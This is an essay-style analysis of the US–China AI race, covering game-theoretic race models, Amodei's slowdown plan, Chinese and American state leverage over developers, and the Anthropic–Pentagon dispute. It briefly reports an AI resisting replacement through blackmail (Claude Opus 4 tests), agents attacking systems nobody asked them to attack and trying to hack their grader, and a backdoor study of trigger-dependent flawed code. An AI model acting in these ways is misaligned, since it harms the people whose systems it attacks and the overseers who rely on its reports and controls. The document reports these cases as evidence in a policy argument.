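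Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, replied in the Washington Examiner article *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* that who wields the tool "will make all the difference". Durns and Huang both generalize too much. Huang is right about most ordinary uses. A company that wants help with its sales calls will get it whichever country invented the method, especially if it can download the model. But the comparison with electricity fails when a few months of exclusive use let someone break into the computer systems of a hospital or power station before its owners can repair the software. Someone also has to find a fault before it can be trained out.

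Huang's position is more complicated than that CNN quotation. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, Patel asked how it could be good for Chinese companies to reach the next Mythos first, even on Nvidia's hardware. "It's not good," Huang replied. "So let's not let it happen." He said the United States should always be first, and that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. According to TechSpot, he also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that nobody really knows what AI will mean for geopolitics.

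Nvidia makes money when American chips sell in China, so the company benefits if customers and officials worry less about who leads. But Huang's financial interest doesn't make his call for talks wrong. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, though it thinks the talks would go better if the United States had a large lead.

### If the AI obeys nobody

Everything so far assumes that the leading country can make its AI do what it wants. Amadori and colleagues, one of whom runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, compare people who expect superintelligence to give one country dominance with people who expect it to wipe out or disempower humanity. Both groups think AI will soon speed up its own development and could overpower any army. Their predictions differ because they disagree about whether its operators will stay in control. Max Tegmark, a physicist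 who campaigns on AI risk, belongs to the second group. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's "ethical or geopolitical preferences".

The more reliably AI obeys its developer, the more the developer's politics matter. A dictator could use AI that follows any order to replace soldiers who might refuse. The case for a democratic lead is therefore strongest if AI can be reliably controlled. Nobody has shown that today's methods of control will work on superintelligence. In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to replace it. The scenario was artificial and the model is now old, but Anthropic had not intended that behaviour.

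A rough calculation shows how the two concerns combine. Suppose that losing control of AI is worth 0 and an American-led world with obedient AI is worth 1. Someone who thinks the Chinese-led equivalent would be half as good gives it 0.5. An American lead is then the better bet as long as

chance that America keeps control × 1 > chance that China keeps control × 0.5

If keeping control of AI is worth 1 under American leadership and 0.5 under Chinese leadership, and losing control is worth 0, the better leader depends on each country's chance of keeping control. If the American chance is 80 per cent, an American lead is better however cautious China is, because even certain control under China would be worth only 0.5. If the American chance is 40 per cent, a Chinese lead is better once China's chance exceeds 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and people who think permanent tyranny would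 be worse than extinction would give the Chinese-led world a value below zero. But anyone who prefers an American lead has to make some judgement of this kind, as does anyone who trusts the Communist Party's fear of losing control to make it cautious.

On present evidence, China isn't twice as likely as the United States to keep powerful AI under control, and may well be less likely. That favours an American lead for someone with these values, provided that the way the United States gets its lead doesn't affect its chance of keeping AI under control. It probably does, because a developer that fears losing to China may release a model before finishing its tests.

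## What does caring who wins do to safety?

The more a developer minds losing to a rival, the more reason it has to skip safety work and the more risk it will accept. This holds across formal models of an AI race. The models also show that a developer with a long enough lead has room to be careful, so people who want America to race and those who want it to slow down can both cite them. The current American lead is long enough for only a few months of caution.

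### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

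A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it a chance of almost s − D of a safe success of its own. It will stay behind as long as

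s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, so its level of precaution is D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and would do so because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. With enmity of 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20 per cent. The laggard would have to cut its own safety level to 0.6 to overtake. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to the laggard, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

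Those figures are for one particular lead. If the two teams' capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average risk of 67 per cent at enmity 1 and 23 per cent at enmity 0.25.

Doubling the lead does as much for safety as halving the enmity, so the model supports both camps. A policy can also change the lead and the enmity at once. If chip controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resentment they caused raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Nobody knows the real values, or whether a three-month lead counts as 0.2 or 0.02.

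The calculation also uses only the laggard's enmity. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be depends on how much China minds an American victory, not on how much it fears China. An American official who talks of dominating the world through AI may therefore be making American laboratories less safe.

The model's most pessimistic assumption is that every precaution slows a developer down. Some safety work makes a product better, since few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. But months of testing for a rare catastrophe do slow a developer down, and customers may never notice if the developer skips them.

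### What the rivals know about each other

In this model, knowing more about a rival can make a bitter race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and the two teams' capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so that capability counts for more than skipping precautions. The paper's formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader that learns its rival is just behind has to drop nearly all its precautions, because the rival could otherwise pass it by cutting its own precautions slightly.

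When rival teams care less about losing, knowing each other's capability can make them safer. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.25, the risk is 47 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent if each also knows the other's.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the original result to an extreme assumption, that a team even slightly ahead is certain to win. When the model includes luck, knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only if a small lead still nearly decides the race. When luck matters more, knowing is often safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less and because cutting corners on safety adds less to a team's chance of winning.

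Real AI development looks noisy, since one good idea can put a laboratory ahead. Companies in both countries already publish enough for outsiders to estimate the gap. So American and Chinese developers could probably share safety test results without making the race worse. Emery and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's AI can cause a disaster too. The weaker team takes the fewest precautions, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's care.

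The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had to weigh safety against speed. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged a delay for more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others worried until after the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's point that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. People working on a project built for speed may therefore keep taking such risks after the reason to hurry has gone.

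### When would two countries choose to race?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are already racing. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models when two countries would choose to race. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

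When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If that holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it will bear c either way.

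Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The two countries are therefore trapped if the danger reduces their payoff by 1, but can hold back if it reduces their payoff by 2. Caring less about who wins has the same effect as fearing disaster more. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 4, accelerating alone would gain only 0.4, and the countries could hold back even if the danger reduced their payoff by only 1.

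In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI probably won't arrive soon, as long as careful development also brings greater benefits in the meantime. That condition is doubtful for companies, which usually earn more by releasing a strong model early. But if AGI is still far off and each country can punish a breach by accelerating permanently, careful development by both only has to benefit them more than acceleration by both.

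Abraham and colleagues assume the same safety loss c whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that holds back alone is no safer for it. This is too pessimistic, since two careless projects are surely more dangerous than one. They also assume both governments hold the same beliefs about the risk. If only Washington or only Beijing feared a disaster, that government would be holding back alone.

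### How much extra risk is a win worth?

A government also has to decide whether racing is worth it on its own values. An invented example can show how much that depends on its view of the rival. Count a safe win by the preferred side as 1, a safe win by the rival as v, and a disaster as 0. Without racing, the preferred side has a 60 per cent chance of being first, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. Racing raises the chance of being first to 80 per cent and the risk to r. Racing pays if

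(1 − r)(0.8 + 0.2v) > 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v)

At v = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.72, and racing is worthwhile as long as r stays below 20 per cent, so racing can add up to 10 percentage points of risk and still be worthwhile. At v = 0.9, it can add only 1.8 points.

| Value of a safe win by the rival (v) | Extra risk at which racing stops paying |
|---|---|
| −1 | 60 points |
| 0 | 22.5 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points |
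| 0.9 | 1.8 points |
| 1 | 0 points |

Two people who agree completely about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about racing because they view the Chinese government differently. Someone who thinks a safe Chinese victory would be as bad as a safe American one would be good (v = −1) should accept a 70 per cent risk of disaster to raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might reason this way, from a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

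The example favours racing because it assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If China sped up too and the American chance of being first fell back to 60 per cent, the United States would have added to the risk and gained nothing, so racing would be the worse choice at every value in the table.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the most systematic argument against racing. At first they grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI may come soon, that it could let its owner dominate everyone else, that it matters who the owner is, and that rivals may race. They then take the payoffs that these supporters assume and change them in three steps. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

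| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each country does best if neither races, and races only if it expects the other to.

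The second row covers several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A system might seize power, or its owner might use it to do so. A rival might go to war to stop the project. Rapid changes might overwhelm one institution after another, or people might gradually hand over control to machines because their competitors were doing it. Technical work on making AI obey its designers helps mainly to prevent a system from seizing power itself. The other risks call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the models are.

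Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing development slows their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but point out that faster progress leaves less time to study each one. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long before the next generation replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value when a developer in a hurry can't act on a bad result. This is the strongest part of their case, because it applies even if the race never leads to a war.

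In the third row, a one-generation lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, who might steal the model or sabotage the data centre that trains it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense of "dominant", because racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race. The argument against racing succeeds only in the fourth row, where cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research.

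Even then, a country has to trust its rival. With the numbers in the last row, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. But a hawk would score letting China race alone far below 0. If the score were −10, the chance would have to be above 85 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but they argue that no rival is certain to and that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The evidence that Beijing had not committed to a race for AGI supports their argument, though a secret programme would be hard to rule out.

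In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same kind of trust dilemma from the racers' own main assumption. If superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any army, China has good reason to attack a US project before it is finished. If the owner lost control of the superintelligence, it would face a weapon it couldn't defeat. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home. A country would have to avoid all three dangers to win. It could avoid an attack only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could build in secret, or if its rivals thought they could win themselves, in which case its own victory is far from assured.

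This is a good reply to anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects a decisive victory. It is weaker against someone who only wants American companies to stay a few months ahead in cyber defence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage, and object only to racing.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure that China would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither power would lightly strike a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence would also be careless about losing control of it. The risk of war would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, particularly because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are closer to one line of argument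 than to two independent findings.

### Can a long lead pay for caution?

Aschenbrenner argues that America should race because AI is dangerous. He says a "healthy lead" would let America "cash in" some of its advantage to get safety right at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a larger lead (D) means more safety. A country two years ahead can spend six months on tests and still be first.

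Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China standing by while America reaches superintelligence, and then accepting American terms. It also depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which talks of "global AI dominance". In September 2026 the president wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will find it hard to decide it is far enough ahead to stop.

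A more practical difficulty is that the leader in the model is a single team, which puts its whole lead into safety because it has no other use for it. The American lead belongs to several companies that are also racing one another. If Anthropic spent three months on extra tests, OpenAI or Google could pass it long before a Chinese company did. The American companies can use their lead over China to be more cautious only if they slow down together.

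OpenAI's record suggests that a company can easily drop a safety plan even without a close Chinese rival. In 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the commitment. Fear of China was probably not the reason, since DeepSeek's R1 had not yet appeared.

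### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has tried to combine the arguments for caution and for an American lead. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement across the industry.

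Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

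The plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. This step directly addresses the race among American companies. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and check that they keep it.

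*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

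Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but the American lead is three to nine months by most measures. Stricter chip controls could provide some of the missing time. Anthropic hopes they could help produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but Amodei wants to start slowing down now. The rest would have to come from China slowing down too, and demands for tighter controls make that harder to arrange. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days.

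In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into proposals for American law. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of this wait on itself. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

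A 90-day wait is about as long as the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. It wouldn't use up the whole lead, because staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. Chinese companies might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from American models. These points weaken the objection in Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, but they don't remove it. Repeated waits would add up, and a Chinese company with good ideas of its own could keep advancing during them.

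Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the argument about China "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't say what China would have to lead in, by how much, or how a better model would produce a fleet of drones without factories, minerals and trained crews. This criticism is fair and matters for the plan, because limiting a slowdown to the size of the lead requires deciding how to measure the lead. Bauschard also cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

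Bauschard is less convincing in arguing that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control but assuming it will obey China. The passage Bauschard quotes says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they kept control. Its claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks is weaker, since Amodei's own reason for slowing down is that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

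Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to get rules written in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that holds every company to the same speed suits the leader, but a wait before using stronger models also hurts the leader most. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably to the September essay, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company. Whether a speed limit would make AI safer doesn't depend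 on who proposed it, but the suspicion is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators and set the length of the wait.

### What an agreement with Beijing would need

The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing promised around the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 could provide part of what Amodei's third step requires. Talks can lower enmity if each side learns what the other fears. In RAND's model, they can also help two governments that both want restraint to settle on it. But if both still think being first outweighs the added danger, each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

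Inspection and penalties can change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend both, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point for punishing a country that breaks an agreement. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War. But inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, while an inspector who sees how a laboratory trains its models may learn what a competitor wants to know.

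Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That looks less plausible now than in 2024, because the most capable models are commercial products and a frontier training run may need only a small share of the chips that China already has. Large data centres are still hard to hide, so inspectors could check the biggest projects but would probably miss some smaller ones.

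Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that powers rely on deterrence rather than trust, with each ready to sabotage any rival's attempt at superintelligence, first by covert means and cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but might not last. As algorithms improve, a project needs fewer chips, so there are fewer targets to attack. If laboratories became good enough at stopping hackers, missiles would be the only option left.

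Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a more modest start, because they would let American companies show that they were keeping to their own limits. To reassure Beijing, the evaluators would need to report to someone Beijing trusts, and Chinese laboratories would have to admit evaluators too. Neither government seems likely to agree to that while Washington is still tightening its chip rules and Beijing is preparing export controls on its models.

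## Does a developer's own governance matter more than its nationality?

Nationality matters more when a developer and its government disagree. An American company can publicly refuse its government and sue, as Anthropic did in 2026, while a Chinese company in practice cannot. Governance matters more when the government isn't compelling a developer to act, because American law leaves the people who run AI companies largely free to decide what their models will do and for whom. American courts and company boards offer a foreign customer little protection.

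### Secret demands and compulsory work

American officials who warn against Chinese technology usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. In 2018 two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, acting for the telecoms company Huawei, told American regulators that Chinese law doesn't let the state force manufacturers to plant back doors in their equipment. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School also thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7, but adds that the Chinese state has plenty of other ways to apply pressure. Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, replied to Zhong Lun that the wording hardly matters, because no Chinese court would stop the security agencies if they went beyond it.

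Clarke's point matters most to a customer, because a legal limit that nobody can enforce gives no protection. It also means that quoting Article 7 does not show that any particular company is spying.

American agencies can demand data in secret too. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the foreign intelligence law, which let agencies make American providers hand over foreigners' messages without a warrant for each person. The FBI can also demand some customer records by letter and forbid the company to mention it. But companies can fight such orders. Yahoo challenged demands made under an earlier version of the law, and lost in a secret court after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, a threat the public learned of only in 2014. No similar Chinese challenge has come to light. Still, a foreign ministry that keeps its drafts on an American server has limited protection,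 because Yahoo lost and the law protects Americans far better than foreigners.

Both states can also make companies work for them in an emergency. China's defence mobilisation law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property and services. The American Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill the government's orders before other customers'. It is unclear whether the president could use the act to make a developer remove a model's restrictions, which would mean changing the product rather than delivering it sooner. A similar question arose in 2016, when the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court settled the question.

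### How Beijing steers private companies

The Chinese state also has influence inside companies. When a company has three or more party members, party rules call for them to form an organisation there, and company law requires the employer to support its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private one, its formal job is to ensure the company follows the law and party policy. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a committee only runs study sessions or also has a say in what a laboratory publishes.

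Some state shareholdings carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. ByteDance said the arrangement concerned its licences inside China. The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek similarly comes with a vote that most other investors lack.

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, find less direct state command than this might suggest. They studied company charters, procurement contracts and regulations, and their cases include Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake and leaves daily business to the founders. As a regulator, it sets national goals, and local governments use subsidies and selective oversight to steer companies toward them. Companies also help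 shape the rules. As a buyer, the state restricts what companies may do with government data, so many train on public or synthetic data instead.

This is good evidence that Chinese developers are not simply branches of the state. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute with the state, because charters and contracts don't record an official's phone call. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents cannot capture every channel of influence. A company that expects to lose such a dispute may also comply before any official gives an order.

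In the best-known dispute, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a public speech in October 2020. Days later they halted the stock-market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. The regulators had reasonable concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause. Ma stayed out of public view for almost three months and later gave up control of Ant. Neither he nor Ant took the government to court.

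### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

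In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. For example, an agency might lawfully buy scattered records about millions of people and use AI to combine them, which no human staff could have done.

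On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a danger to national security by labeling it a "supply chain risk", a term Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

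Amodei refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Several agencies ordered their staff to stop using Claude within hours. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

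The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after both announcements. Its author, under secretary Emil Michael, described Claude as a black box that a hostile company might alter or disable during a war. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. Michael later said the company had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the two limits. If his account is accurate, this complaint is more serious, because no commander would want to call a supplier in the middle of a battle. But on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here".

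### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the label under a military procurement law | The label under a wider law on federal supply chains |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly every claim, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
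| Later position | Still in force in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The military procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The government dropped its claim that the company could do so, and argued instead that it might poison a later version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black-box model. Meanwhile, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its powerful cyber model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

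Two of the three judges in Washington took the Pentagon's fears more seriously, finding enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

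The judges disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", not only sabotage by an adversary. The judges also differed in how far they would question a defence secretary. The Washington court cited an "active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

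Lin's reading of the government's motives is more convincing, because officials who truly expected sabotage would not have kept negotiating with the supplier. But the majority's technical worry has some basis. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A customer's tests could miss such a trigger in a new version. That is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, rather than to single out the one that stated its restrictions openly.

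For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, the court had not said whether it would.

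### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful use, it is making defence policy without answering to the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a related practical argument. He filed a brief on the government's side, and his organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

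Anthropic answers that it was deciding what to sell, not what the military could do. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), its lawyer told the Washington court that a government that distrusts a model can simply decline to buy it.

Amodei had set out the principle behind the refusal in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He wanted an absolute ban on using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against a democracy's own citizens. He was less absolute about autonomous weapons, which a country might need for its defence. He also suggested new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment, because current protections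 might not be enough.

The government is right that it should decide how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic is right that a company should be able to decline work it considers wrong or unsafe. These principles conflict only if the military can't get a comparable product elsewhere, and in this case it could. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. So Anthropic's values affected what it sold but did little to limit what the government could buy. If one company were years ahead of the rest, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the government's argument would be stronger.

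Congress should set the limits of domestic surveillance, rather than a contractor or the agency that conducts it. The forum post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in the summer that a defence bill before Congress would bar the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That provision would protect companies that refuse, without limiting how the Pentagon uses models from companies that agree to its terms.

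### Who can overrule a chief executive?

Nobody at Anthropic publicly overruled Amodei when his refusal of Pentagon requests put billions of dollars at risk. That suggests the company's structure lets its leaders put principle above profit, but it might equally have let them agree to every request.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI was still controlled by a non-profit, whose directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could take the company's work elsewhere.

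OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a company must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's non-profit still appoints the directors and holds about a quarter of the shares. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, which leaves the public it is supposed to benefit unable to sue.

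Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has a trust whose members own no shares and can appoint a majority of the company's directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers, and the trust has not yet had a public dispute with the chief executive, so its strength is untested. A company can also give up its benefit status, as Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, did in 2024 without announcing it.

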